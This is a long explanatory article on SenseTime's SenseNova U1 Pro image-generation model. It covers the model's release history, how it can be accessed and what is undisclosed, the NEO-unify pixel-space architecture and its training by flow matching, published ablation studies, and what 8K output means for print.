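# SenseNova U1 Pro: SenseTime's image model with 8K output

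## What SenseTime released and the terms needed to follow it

SenseNova U1 Pro is an image-generation model from the Chinese AI company SenseTime. A user describes a picture in words, can add reference images, and receives a finished image such as a poster or infographic. SenseTime released the production version (正式版) as an online service on 21 September 2026. People use it through Raccoon, the company's office assistant app, and businesses can connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API).

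The model can produce images at up to 8K resolution and in custom aspect ratios, according to TechNode's *SenseTime releases SenseNova U1 Pro image model with up to 8K output* (2026). On a display, 8K means 7,680 by 4,320 pixels, or about 33 million, sixteen times as many as full HD. SenseTime recommends the model for infographics, posters, architectural visualizations and other material that needs a consistent layout and style. It credits the results to an interleaved chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that alternates between text and draft images. SenseTime also claims that the images match those of the top foreign models, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) in *商汤发布 SenseNova U1 Pro 正式版图片创作模型，至高支持 8K 分辨率及特殊长宽比* (2026).

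SenseNova U1 Pro is intended for people who have office or design work to deliver. *公众号插图、秋招物料、潮玩设计，实测商汤SenseNova U1 Pro* (2026), a hands-on test by the technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) on the day of the release, gives a fair idea of the range of tasks: a poster for a rap festival, a cover and illustrations for an online article, a matching set of recruitment materials, a collectible toy, and small corrections to existing pictures, such as a change of clothes.

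### The company

SenseTime trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange and is best known for facial recognition. SenseTime (2026) reported revenue of 3.79 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, up 30.4% from a year earlier, and its income from generative AI more than doubled in the third quarter. The company says it has had the largest share of China's market for computer vision (software that analyzes images) for ten years in a row. Its standing in generative AI is weaker. *Sanctioned Chinese AI Firm SenseTime Releases Image Model Built for Speed* reports that the company was no longer among China's leading AI developers by the time it released the first U1 model in April.

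The word "sanctioned" in that title refers to repeated US government measures against SenseTime over allegations about its facial recognition technology. The technology allegedly helped power surveillance systems that Chinese authorities used to monitor and detain Uyghurs and other minority groups in Xinjiang. SenseTime denies the allegations. *Sanctioned Chinese AI Firm SenseTime Releases Image Model Built for Speed* (2026) reports that US firms face restrictions on investing in SenseTime and need a licence to sell it certain technologies. These limits, as described there, apply to money and technology going to the company. They do not settle whether a business abroad may buy images from it. The same article presents open releases as one way for SenseTime to keep working with researchers in other countries despite the sanctions. That helps explain why the company gives away its smaller image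 models, though U1 Pro itself is a hosted service.

### From the June statement to the September release

SenseTime talked about U1 Pro for months before customers could buy it. In late June, it said the model was in development and would probably launch in the second half of 2026, with an invitation-only test planned for July. It also said U1 Pro would be measured against (对标) GPT Image 2, OpenAI's image model. The Chinese verb expresses an ambition to rival that model, and SenseTime gave no test result with it. The Hong Kong financial news service etnet (經濟通) reported the statement in *【ＡＩ】商湯(20)旗下「日日新」大模型企業級Token使用量在5月單月實現7倍增長* (2026).

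The announcement followed on 18 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to 新浪科技's *直击WAIC丨商汤“U1 Pro”发布* (2026), SenseTime presented four abilities: professional design quality, native 8K output, close control of text and fine detail, and a loop in which the model plans, checks and revises an image over dozens of rounds. One demonstration piece was an ink-style scroll about the history of the conference since 2018, four times as wide as it was high and crowded with landmarks and small lettering.

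Many reports treated the July presentation as the release itself. The Securities Times (证券时报), a Chinese financial daily, wrote that afternoon in *商汤科技发布新模型日日新U1 Pro 对标GPT-Image 2* that SenseTime had "officially released" (正式发布) the model. SenseTime's press text, reproduced in 千龙网's *大模型范式里程碑！商汤科技旗舰级“SenseNova U1 Pro”正式发布* (2026), used the same words. Headlines two months later also contained 正式 ("official"), so the two events are easy to confuse in English, but the Chinese terms differ. 正式发布 means formally presenting a product, while 正式版 means the version of the software that follows previews and tests. When SenseTime presented the model in July, 新浪科技 mentioned no app or API through which the public could use it. SenseTime put the production version into Raccoon and its API in September.

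This two-month gap makes the July material weaker evidence about the current model. The scroll and the other pieces came from an earlier version than the one now on sale, and neither TechNode nor IT之家 lists any changes between the two. SenseTime also chose the pictures for a stage presentation, so they would be weak evidence of typical quality even if the version were the same.

The description of the product also changed. In June and July SenseTime called U1 Pro a foundation for agents (智能体基座), meaning programs that carry out long, many-step tasks, and spoke of uniting "understanding, generation and action" in one model. In September the label was "image-creation model" (图片创作模型), and SenseTime's homepage, *SenseNova Foundation Model Series*, uses a similar one, "The Flagship Image Generation Model". The narrower label was in use before September, however. DoNews' *商汤发布SenseNova U1 Pro图片创作模型*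 (2026), an automatically written news brief, used it on the day of the July announcement, and the June statement had already named visual design as the main field of use.

SenseTime's own examples suggest that the narrower label is also the more accurate one. The July press text, reprinted in *商汤科技发布旗舰级SenseNova U1 Pro* (曾, 2026), includes a project on the football World Cup. Raccoon did the continuing analysis of the tournament with its own add-on skills, and U1 Pro turned match data into one large chart. In another example, U1 Pro designed the characters and 22 consecutive shots for a film, and SenseTime's video tools took over from there. In both cases U1 Pro produced images, and the "action" came at least partly from the software around it.

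### The smaller models of the same family

U1 Pro is the flagship of a series whose other models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. SenseTime launched the first of these, U1, on 28 April 2026, according to Shao's *SenseTime unveils AI model for rapid image-text processing* (2026). A preview of U1.5 appeared at the end of July, followed in August by U1.5 Lite, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and produces native 4K images, according to TechNode's *SenseTime open sources 8B multimodal model with native 4K image output* (2026). U1.6 came out on 24 November and was the first of the open 8-billion-parameter models able to correct its own pictures, IT Home (IT之家) reported in *商汤发布并开源 SenseNova U1.6 原生多模态模型，能自己修正图片错误*.

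SenseTime announced U1 Pro before U1.5 and put it on sale before U1.6, although the names suggest that Pro came last. A feature of U1.6 may therefore have come from Pro, or SenseTime may have developed it separately. The company's announcements do not show which.

### Access, price and what SenseTime has disclosed

Raccoon gives U1 Pro a large potential audience. In June, before the model was available there, SenseTime said the office version of Raccoon had reached 20 million total users, 2.1 million weekly active users and more than 10,000 business customers, 經濟通 reported. 智东西 tested the model through Raccoon and SenseNova Studio, SenseTime's website for trying its models, and described the API as a service for enterprise customers. Little else about the terms of access is public.

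| Matter | What is known about U1 Pro |
|---|---|
| Ways to use it | Raccoon, SenseNova Studio, API for enterprise customers |
| Price per image, or subscription | Not found |
| Permitted image sizes | Up to 8K, with custom aspect ratios; no list of sizes and no limit on proportions found |
| Availability outside China | Not found |
| Architecture | NEO-unify, by name |
| Number of parameters | Not found |
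| Training data | Not found |
| Weights for download | None found |
| Technical report | None found |

We found no price list or table of image sizes for U1 Pro, but SenseTime may well have published them in the developer documentation on its own platform. SenseTime offers U1.6 through its Token Plan, a scheme for using its models, and in November it let Raccoon users work with a different model, SenseNova 6.8 Flash, free until 1 December, according to IT之家's *商汤发布日日新 SenseNova6.8Flash 正式版模型，支持动态 PPT 及 3D 设计*. Neither offer includes a price for an 8K image from U1 Pro. A design studio needs that price to know whether it can afford to generate several large images and choose among them.

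The missing technical details matter more for explaining how the model works. Without a parameter count, nobody outside the company can say whether U1 Pro is a larger U1 or a model of similar size with better training. Outsiders also cannot check whether a test's subjects were in the training data without a description of that data. Without the weights, outside researchers cannot measure the model's internal parts and can only send it requests and study the images it returns.

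The best technical source on U1 Pro is therefore the paper *SenseNova-U1* (2026), which describes a different model, the open U1, in detail. SenseTime has confirmed one link between the two models, saying in the July press text that NEO-unify, the architecture of U1, is the technical core of U1 Pro. An architecture is a plan for how the parts of a network fit together. Two models can share an architecture but differ in size, training and individual parts.

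SenseTime's open models show that their components can change quickly. In U1, a small final network reconstructs each square of the image separately, which can leave a visible grid at high resolution. By the end of July, SenseTime had replaced this network with a different component for U1.5, as ComfyUI Wiki's *SenseNova-U1.5 Preview* (2026) explains. U1 Pro, announced two weeks earlier, may use either component or another one. Scores do not carry over between models either. The two versions of U1 in *SenseNova-U1* share an architecture, but they averaged 35.0 and 32.6 points on one test of whether drawing pictures helps a model to reason. The paper is good evidence about the family's design and the problems its engineers had to solve, but it does not prove how U1 Pro works, and its scores apply only to U1.

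### Pixels, tokens, attention and noise

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each a small dot of a single colour. The computer stores each pixel as three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Resolution is the number of pixels in the grid, usually given as width by height. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has a little over one million pixels, so storing it takes more than three million numbers. Doubling both the width and the height quadruples the number of pixels, so the computing resources needed rise quickly for large formats.

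U1 cuts an image into patches, square blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, and handles each patch as one unit instead of treating every pixel separately. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 patches in all. Software similarly splits the text prompt into words and pieces of words. These units of text and the image patches are both called tokens, and the network represents each token as a long list of numbers. Because text and image tokens have the same form, one network can process them in a single sequence.

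The network that does this is a transformer, the type also used in chatbots. It has many successive layers, each of which revises the list of numbers for every token. Part of this revision processes each token separately, and the other part, called attention, passes information between tokens. For the prompt "a white house with a red door", attention passes information from the words "red" and "door" to the patches where the door will be. It also passes information between neighbouring patches, so that the edges of the door line up.

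Attention works as follows. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The query represents what the token needs, the key represents what it has to offer, and the value is the content that it passes on. To update token i, the network compares its query with the key of every token j by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It divides the sum by √d, where d is the length of the lists, to keep the numbers in a workable range:

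score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The softmax function then converts the scores for token i into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for token i is the weighted average of all the values v, so it comes mostly from the tokens with high scores. During training, the network learns to compute queries, keys and values that give useful tokens high scores.

Because the network compares every token with every other, n tokens require n² scores. The square image above has 1,024 patches, so it requires about one million scores each time the network applies attention. An image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels has 4,096 patches and requires nearly 17 million scores, so quadrupling the number of pixels makes the comparison take sixteen times as much work.

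Most image models start from noise, a grid of random numbers that looks like television static, whereas a chatbot produces its answer one token at a time. To train an image model, developers mix real pictures with noise in varying proportions. The network is given each mixture with the picture's description and estimates how the mixture must change to get closer to the picture. After training on a very large number of these mixtures, the network can start from noise alone. It estimates the change that would bring the grid closer to an image matching the prompt, makes a small part of that change, and repeats. The broad layout usually appears first and the fine detail later.

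Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Users often generate many versions and keep the best, which Chinese users call "drawing cards" (抽卡), after the random draws in mobile games. In July, SenseTime presented U1 Pro as a remedy for this, according to 新浪科技.

Other image models commonly include a variational autoencoder, or VAE, a separate network in two halves. The first half compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, and the second half restores a full-size picture from that grid. In a typical design, each side shrinks to an eighth, so 1,024 by 1,024 pixels become 128 by 128 positions with several numbers at each. The image model removes the noise in this small grid, which takes much less computation, and the VAE then expands the result into pixels. The compression loses some detail. A slightly blurred leaf still looks like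 a leaf, but a Chinese character a few pixels high can lose the stroke that distinguishes it from another character. NEO-unify has no VAE, and its network produces the pixels directly.

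## How one network turns a prompt into pixels

U1 Pro is built on NEO-unify, an architecture that represents language and images in a common form and no longer separates understanding pictures from generating them, according to the July press text that 千龙网 reproduced. The layers and sizes below are from the open U1 and may differ in U1 Pro.

### The arrangement that NEO-unify replaces

A typical image model is a chain of three networks. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers, a generator uses them to remove noise from the VAE's compressed grid, and the VAE turns that grid into the full-size picture. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, this way.

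A system that also answers questions about pictures usually needs a vision encoder, a network that converts a picture into numbers describing its content. Recognizing a dog depends mostly on high-level meaning, while drawing one also requires the texture of the fur. According to *What Generation Knows* (2026), this difference led many developers to use a VAE for generation and a separate encoder, trained to match pictures with text, for understanding.

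SenseTime's researchers object to this split. They argue in *SenseNova-U1* that the two networks learn with different goals, so the system represents the same picture one way when analyzing it and another way when drawing it, and needs extra modules to connect the two. They also argue that the VAE's compression limits what the generator can express, and that a pretrained vision encoder keeps biases from its earlier training. SenseTime's March 2026 blog post *NEO-unify* summarized the alternative in the slogan "No VE! No VAE!", where VE stands for vision encoder.

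### From a picture and a prompt to one sequence

Suppose a user gives U1 a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel photograph and asks it to make a jacket bright yellow. The model has to process the instruction, the photograph and a grid of noise that will become the new picture.

The photograph first passes through two convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at regularly spaced positions on a grid, and its stride is the distance between those positions. The first layer has a stride of 16 and reduces the photograph to 64 by 64 positions. The second has a stride of 2 and reduces that to 32 by 32. Each remaining position corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel patch and becomes one token. The noise grid goes through layers of the same design.

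SenseTime calls this entrance "near-lossless", but how much detail it can keep depends partly on the token size. A patch contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. In the 8B version of U1, each token is a list of 4,096 numbers, which is enough to hold them all, though the layers may still lose some detail. Tokens in the A3B version have only 2,048 numbers, so it must compress the patch.

The model adds numbers encoding row and column to each image token, and special markers show where an image begins and ends. The photograph and the noise supply 1,024 tokens each, the instruction adds a few more, and all enter one sequence.

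U1 uses position again inside attention, where it rotates the entries of each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. This makes the attention score sensitive to the distance between two tokens. Of the 128 entries in each query or key, 64 encode the place in the sequence, 32 the row and 32 the column. Text tokens have row and column zero. One attention operation can therefore handle both word order and image layout.

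### Two sets of weights with shared attention

Understanding and generation can still conflict when everything is in one sequence. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) explains that early unified models used a single visual representation for both tasks, and that later studies found the tasks could interfere with each other. NEO-unify addresses this with a Mixture-of-Transformers (MoT), in which every layer has two complete sets of weights, one for understanding and one for generation. Each set has its own query, key and value weights, normalization (which keeps the numbers in a stable range) and feedforward block (which processes each token separately).

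The type of token determines which set of weights processes it. Text and clean images (those without added noise) go through the understanding stream, while noisy patches of the image being generated go through the generation stream. In attention, a query from one stream can match keys from the other. In the jacket example, a noisy patch can draw on the word "yellow" and on the jacket in the photograph at every layer, although different weights processed those tokens.

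SenseTime released U1 in two sizes. In the 8B version, every token uses all the weights of its stream. The A3B version divides the feedforward blocks into many smaller networks called experts, and a small router, trained with the rest of the model, selects eight of them for each token.

| | U1 8B | U1 A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 42 | 48 |
| Numbers per token | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Parameters for understanding | 8.2 billion | 30.0 billion |
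| Parameters for generation | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Experts for understanding / generation | 1 / 1 | 128 / 32 |
| Parameters active for one token | about 8 billion | about 3 billion |

The name "8B" therefore understates the size of the download. According to SenseTime's model card for *SenseNova-U1*, it stands for about 8 billion parameters for understanding and another 8 billion for generation. In the card, SenseTime also places both versions in a "Lite series" and says it plans larger ones. U1 Pro could be one of these, but the company has not confirmed it.

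### Which tokens may draw on which

The sequence contains tokens with different roles, so U1 restricts the flow of information between them.

| Token being updated | May draw on | May not draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Earlier text and earlier clean images | Later tokens and all noise |
| Patch of a clean image | Earlier text and clean images, and every patch of its own image | Later tokens and all noise |
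| Noisy patch | Earlier text and clean images, and every noisy patch of its own image | Later tokens |

The rule for text comes from language models. U1 writes text one token at a time, so later tokens do not exist yet when it chooses the next one. If training let a token draw on the tokens after it, the model could copy the next token instead of learning to predict it.

Patches have no such order, so all patches of one image exchange information in both directions. The left edge of a roof, for example, has to line up with the right edge.

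The ban on drawing from noise keeps the random content of an unfinished picture out of the representations used for understanding and reasoning, according to *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), the paper on U1's successor, which retains these rules. The ban also saves computation, because the prompt's keys and values never depend on the noise and so stay the same while the picture changes. DiffSynth-Studio, an open-source toolkit for image models, describes the procedure for U1.5 in its guide, also called *SenseNova-U1*. The software processes the prompt once, stores the keys and values, and reuses them at each of 50 steps, so that only the noisy patches go through the network again.

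After the last layer, the understanding stream passes to an output layer that scores every token in the vocabulary as the possible next piece of text. The generation stream passes to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of a few simple layers, which converts each token directly into the 3,072 colour values of its patch. The MLP is the component that can leave a visible grid.

### Training the network to remove noise

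U1 learns to remove noise by flow matching. The training software mixes a real picture x with a noise grid ε according to this formula:

z = t·x + (1 − t)·σ·ε

The number t runs from 0, where the mixture z is pure noise, to 1, where z is the clean picture. The noise scale σ sets the strength of the noise and depends on the image size. The network receives the prompt, z, t and σ, and outputs x̂, its estimate of the clean picture.

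The training software then converts this estimate into a velocity, the rate at which the mixture should change to reach the picture by t = 1. It computes the correct velocity in the same way from the real picture:

predicted velocity = (x̂ − z) / (1 − t)

correct velocity = (x − z) / (1 − t)

The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the square of the difference between the two velocities, averaged over the pixels.

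For example, let one colour value of one pixel have the true value x = 0.8, with σ = 1, noise ε = −0.5 and t = 0.75. The mixture is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = 0.475, and the correct velocity is (0.8 − 0.475) / 0.25 = 1.3. If the network estimates 0.7 instead of 0.8, its velocity is (0.7 − 0.475) / 0.25 = 0.9. The velocities differ by 0.4, so the loss is 0.4² = 0.16.

The colour estimate was off by only 0.1, a squared error of 0.01. Dividing the error by 1 − t before squaring it made the loss sixteen times as large. At t = 0, the same error would give a loss of only 0.01. Measuring the loss in velocities therefore puts more weight on mistakes made when the picture is nearly finished and little time remains to correct them.

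To generate a picture, U1 uses the same conversion without knowing the right answer. Each small step follows the predicted velocity:

new z = z + (change in t) × predicted velocity

In the example, a step from t = 0.75 to t = 0.80 changes the value from 0.475 to 0.475 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.52. The network then makes a new estimate from the updated grid. A single jump to t = 1 would land on the current estimate of 0.7, including its error. Many small steps let the network revise its estimate as the picture becomes clearer.

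### Why the network estimates the clean picture

Many image models have their network output the noise or the velocity directly. Given the mixture and any one of the noise, the velocity and the clean image, the other two can be calculated, but the choice of output makes a large difference when the patches are large. U1 takes its solution from *Back to Basics* (Li and He, 2025), which calls its model JiT, for "Just image Transformers".

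Their argument starts from the common assumption that very few of the possible combinations of pixel values look like a natural photograph. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and edges tend to continue, so a network can describe a clean patch with far fewer numbers than the patch has pixels. Noise has no such regularity, since every value is independent of the rest. A network that predicts the noise, or a velocity that contains it, must therefore carry thousands of unrelated values through all its layers, while one that predicts the clean patch can discard most of them.

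Li and He first tested this on artificial data. They took points that two numbers could describe, embedded them in spaces of up to 512 dimensions, and trained small networks with 256 units per layer on them. Networks that predicted noise or velocity did poorly at 16 dimensions and failed completely at 512, where the network that predicted the clean data still worked.

They then trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. In both tests below, the network had 768 numbers per token and the researchers measured the loss in velocities.

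| What the network predicts | Patches of 4 × 4 pixels (48 values) | Patches of 16 × 16 pixels (768 values) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 3.55 | 8.62 |
| Velocity | 3.46 | 96.53 |
| Noise | 3.63 | 372.38 |

The choice of what to predict hardly mattered with small patches, but with large ones only predicting the clean picture gave usable results. Changing the loss or the noise level did not fix the other two options. The method also worked at U1's patch size of 32 by 32 pixels. On 512 by 512 pictures, the basic JiT model reached an FID of 4.02 after longer training, even though each patch contained four times as many values as the token representing it.

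These models generated pictures from category labels such as "goldfish", which is much easier than following a long prompt. Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026), at Alibaba and several universities, later found a milder form of the same advantage with text prompts. In *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, they converted a trained VAE-based model to work directly on pixels. Both velocity prediction and clean-picture prediction worked from this starting point, but clean-picture prediction scored better throughout training.

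### Strengthening the influence of the prompt

A network trained this way tends to follow prompts too loosely. U1 counters this with classifier-free guidance, a common technique that compares the network's predictions with and without the prompt. In training, the software removes the text from 10% of the examples, and both the text and any reference images from another 10%, so that the network learns to work without them. During generation, U1 computes both velocities and exaggerates the difference:

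guided velocity = velocity without the text + γ × (velocity with the text − velocity without it)

*SenseNova-U1* recommends γ = 4. If a pixel's velocity is 0.8 without the prompt and 0.9 with it, the guided velocity is 0.8 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.2. This makes the prompt's effect on that pixel four times as strong, but the network has to run twice per step.

In an edit, both calculations include the source photograph, but only one includes the instruction. The difference between them isolates the requested change, such as the yellow jacket. A separate setting controls how strongly reference images influence the output. U1's developers got the best results with a value of 1, which doesn't amplify that influence. They think this suggests the model already follows reference images well.

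### What SenseTime's experiments support

*SenseNova-U1* includes ablation studies, which test what individual design choices contribute. SenseTime ran some of them on an earlier NEO-unify model with 2 billion parameters.

The researchers tested whether the understanding stream keeps enough detail to rebuild a picture. They kept that stream's weights fixed and trained the generation stream to reconstruct photographs from the understanding stream's output. After 90,000 training steps, the model reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 31.56 and a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.85 on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. PSNR rises as the average squared pixel error falls, while SSIM compares local patterns and has a maximum of 1.

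SenseTime has published two different results for the comparison model, the VAE of the image generator FLUX. The paper gives it a PSNR of 31.56, the same as NEO-unify's, and an SSIM of 0.93. SenseTime's March post gives 32.65 and 0.91. By the March figures, NEO-unify's squared error was nearly 30% larger. The VAE preserved local structure better in both versions, so "near-lossless" is fair only if it allows for a visible difference from the original.

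Nobody had trained the frozen stream to preserve pixels for this task, yet its output contained most of what the generation stream needed. In the paper's comparison table, a system built on DINOv2, a pretrained vision encoder, had a PSNR of only 18.36 on smaller pictures. But photographs of everyday scenes are a weak test for U1 Pro's main uses, and a missing stroke in a small Chinese character barely changes the average error over a whole picture.

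The same 2-billion-parameter model also learned to edit pictures while its understanding stream was frozen. After 60,000 training steps on public data, it scored 3.32 on ImgEdit, a test of editing by instruction. Bagel, an open model that also combines understanding and generation, scored 3.20. The frozen stream evidently passed on enough of the source picture for the generation stream to preserve the parts the user had not asked to change.

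#### Do understanding and generation help each other?

For the 8B model, SenseTime trained both streams together and tracked their scores. Generation improved quickly, and understanding remained stable even though examples of it made up a minority of the data and had little weight in the loss. The researchers conclude that the two abilities "co-evolve" with minimal conflict. The experiment supports the claim of minimal conflict, but it cannot show that the two abilities help each other, because the researchers describe no comparison with models trained on only one task.

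Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) later made part of that comparison in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*. They started with a language model of 1.7 billion parameters and trained it largely on U1's data, with the same patch size and no VAE or vision encoder. The team comes from Nanyang Technological University and SenseTime and includes U1's project lead, so the study is not independent, though it reports some results unfavourable to some unified designs.

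The researchers compared three ways of assigning weights. The first used one set for all tokens. The second used one set for text and another for all images, clean or noisy. The third, which U1 uses, had a separate set only for noisy patches. The table shows average scores for reading text in images and for spatial and visual tasks, followed by scores on GenEval2, which tests whether a generated picture matches its prompt, and HPSv3, which automatically estimates human preference. Higher is better in every column.

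| Weights | Training | Reading text | Spatial and visual tasks | GenEval2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | One task | 71.96 | 60.72 | 51.16 | 7.05 |
| All shared | Both tasks | 72.12 | 61.77 | 51.03 | 5.92 |
| Text / all images | One task | 66.84 | 59.54 | 57.55 | 7.72 |
| Text / all images | Both tasks | 62.11 | 57.49 | 63.47 | 7.97 |
| Clean tokens / noisy patches | Both tasks | 72.09 | 62.38 | 63.96 | 7.90 |

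With fully shared weights, training on both tasks slightly improved understanding but made the pictures worse. With separate weights for all images, it improved the pictures but made understanding worse. U1's arrangement came close to the best result on every measure, which is good evidence that it matters where the boundary between the two sets of weights is placed.

There is less evidence of mutual benefit in U1's own design, because the table has no single-task versions of it. Wu and colleagues also trained it differently, devoting an additional 20% of the data to reconstructing partly masked pictures, which may account for some of the improvement.

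In further experiments, the team found that training on one task can improve performance on a related one. Training on drawing geometric diagrams made the model better at solving geometry problems, and for pairs of tasks in vector graphics and 3D space, training on either task improved the other. For edits that require reasoning, a single model trained end to end outperformed a pipeline in which one model wrote an explicit instruction and another carried it out. This last result is relevant to U1 Pro, which SenseTime presents as a model that plans and corrects its own pictures.

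Research on other unified models is less favourable. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) compared such models with the understanding-only models they were built from and found that adding generation reduced understanding on most tasks. It attributes this to the two abilities interfering through shared parameters, the problem that separate streams are meant to solve. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) sums up several controlled studies as showing that training in understanding helps generation, which is the useful effect for a customer who wants posters, while training in generation helps understanding only in some cases.

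#### Does the design need less data?

SenseTime also claims high data efficiency. The curves for the 8B model show generation and editing scores rising with more training data, but most models improve this way, so the claim needs a comparison with another model. SenseTime's March post compares NEO-unify with Bagel, which scored lower after training on more tokens. The two models come from different developers, with different data and training methods, so the difference in efficiency could come from data quality as easily as from the absence of a VAE.

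### The case for keeping a VAE

The VAE did better in the best controlled comparison, at least early in training. Jiang and colleagues trained two versions of Z-Image, an image model with 6 billion parameters, using the same architecture, data and computing budget. One worked in a VAE's compressed grid and the other directly on pixels. The VAE version learned recognizable objects and layouts much earlier and stayed ahead on two tests of how well pictures match their prompts. The pixel version did not catch up, even with more than 20 billion training pairs of images and text.

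The researchers suggest that a VAE, besides saving computation, has already learned which regularities matter in pictures and removes much of the redundant detail. A pixel model has to learn these regularities along with everything else. This disadvantage may be somewhat smaller for U1, because its generation stream learns alongside an understanding stream that SenseTime had already trained on pictures. No published experiment has measured how much this helps.

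In the same study, Jiang and colleagues also trained a model with a VAE and then converted it to produce pixels directly. The converted model scored higher than the original on two tests of prompt following, GenEval (0.7644 against 0.7510) and DPG (87.60 against 86.91), and slightly lower on a test of long text in images (0.9252 against 0.9332). A network can thus produce good pixels without a VAE at the end, but training it that way from the beginning appears to take a lot of compute, which is a reason to remove the VAE later. The converted model learned slowly and showed local flaws when it started with patches of 32 pixels. It did much better when the researchers started with patches of 16 pixels and enlarged them afterwards.

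How faithfully a model reconstructs images is a poor guide to the quality of the new images it generates. In *Lossless Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), a standard VAE restored images with a PSNR of only 26.02, while raw pixels lose nothing by definition. The generator trained with that VAE still beat the pixel version on three measures of text-to-image quality, scoring 0.58, 0.80 and 0.69 against 0.50, 0.75 and 0.64. SenseTime's reconstruction experiment therefore measures how much detail NEO-unify preserves, but it is weak evidence of how well U1 generates images.

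VAEs are also getting better at small text, where SenseTime's objection seems strongest. Alibaba's Qwen team built one that shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 32, the same as U1's patches. In the examples in the *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), words remain distinguishable after this compression, while competing VAEs smear them. Lost strokes are therefore a weakness of particular VAEs that better training can reduce.

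The argument for a separate vision encoder is weaker. In *Tuna-2*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), a team led from Meta, tested it by building two models that generate pixels without a VAE. One had a pretrained vision encoder, and the other received patches through a simple entrance layer, much as U1 does. The model with the encoder learned faster at first. After enough training, the two were comparable at generating pictures, and the simpler model was better at most tests of understanding. It scored 81.7 against 77.8 on counting objects, and 59.2 against 57.6 on finding small details. The test used patches of 16 pixels, so it does not settle whether U1's larger patches preserve as much. It does show that a group outside SenseTime could build a competitive model without either component.

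SenseTime has since returned to using a pretrained network in training. For U1.5, it added a loss called LPIPS, which compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the generated picture and the real one. According to *SenseNova-U1.5*, this improves fine detail and local consistency. The recognition network is used only in training, so the finished model still runs without a vision encoder or a VAE. SenseTime has not said whether it trained U1 Pro with this loss.

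## How the image size reaches 8K and what that costs

NEO-unify has no VAE to do the final enlargement, so its main network must do all the extra computation for a larger picture. SenseTime limits this computation mainly by using large patches, which cause other problems.

### What "8K" means for U1 Pro

TechNode's September report doesn't give pixel dimensions for U1 Pro's 8K output, and image models do not always follow the 8K display format of 7,680 × 4,320. The open model, U1, has a default size of 2,048 × 2,048. The *SenseNova-U1* model card also includes a widescreen example at 2,720 × 1,536, which has almost the same number of pixels. In U1, "2K" therefore refers to an approximate total number of pixels, and the image's shape can vary.

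If U1 Pro follows this convention, 8K could mean up to 8,192 × 8,192, or 67 million pixels, about twice as many as an 8K display. If the label describes only the longest side, a scroll four times as wide as it is high, like the one SenseTime presented in July, would be 7,680 × 1,920, or less than 15 million pixels. The calculations below use the 8K display format.

The accepted proportions are just as uncertain. In 智东西's test, the journalists' prompts requested a 1,024 × 544 illustration and a 900 × 383 article cover. The illustration divides exactly into 32 by 17 patches of U1's size, but the cover does not divide evenly. A model with such patches could generate the cover at 896 × 384, and other software could then adjust it. The test shows that users can request a size in the prompt, but not how the service produces it.

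The open models have clearer rules on image size. SGLang, a software project for running AI models, accepts any width and height divisible by 32 for U1.5. Its developers warn that quality may fall at dimensions that were not in the training data. The same is probably true of U1 Pro, so it is worth testing a very wide or very tall banner before planning a campaign around it.

Some competing services are limited to much smaller sizes. FLUX.2, an image model from the German company Black Forest Labs, accepts any proportions but produces at most 4 megapixels (for example, 2,048 × 2,048), according to the company's *What aspect ratios and output dimensions are supported?*. The service automatically resizes anything larger, and the company recommends 2 megapixels or less for the best quality and speed. An 8K picture has about eight times as many pixels as the FLUX.2 maximum. Kling Image 4.0, like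 U1 Pro, offers 8K.

### What the extra pixels are worth in print

Printers commonly ask for 300 pixels per inch for material read up close. At that density, an image of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels prints at about 65 by 37 cm, while one 2,048 pixels wide prints only about 17 cm wide.

Small text benefits most from the higher resolution. A character in 8-point type is about 33 pixels high at 300 pixels per inch, roughly the height of one patch. If a designer stretched the 2,048-pixel picture to the same 65 cm, that character would be only 9 pixels high. Many Chinese characters have more than ten strokes, and 9 pixels are too few to keep them apart.

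SenseTime claims in its July press text, reproduced by 千龙网, that text, lines and icons stay clear when the picture is enlarged and hold up at print and exhibition quality. The file has enough pixels for a 65 cm poster. On an exhibition wall three metres wide, it would provide only 65 pixels per inch, which is acceptable from a distance but not for small captions read up close. At either size, the model also has to draw the characters correctly, which a high pixel count does not guarantee.

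### Generating, enlarging and tiling

In the same text, SenseTime describes the 8K output as native (原生). In native generation, the network removes noise from the full-size picture itself. Every patch can exchange information with every other patch, so a border can run straight across a poster and distant parts can share a style. The network also draws small letters at their final size. The disadvantages are that native generation takes a lot of computation and requires training on large pictures.

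Image models often fail at sizes they were not trained on. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model, was trained on images of 512 × 512 pixels. At 1,024 × 1,024 it often produces repeated objects or people with two heads, according to *Dimensions*, a documentation page from Runware, which hosts image models. Runware advises customers who need more pixels to generate at the size the model was trained on and enlarge the result.

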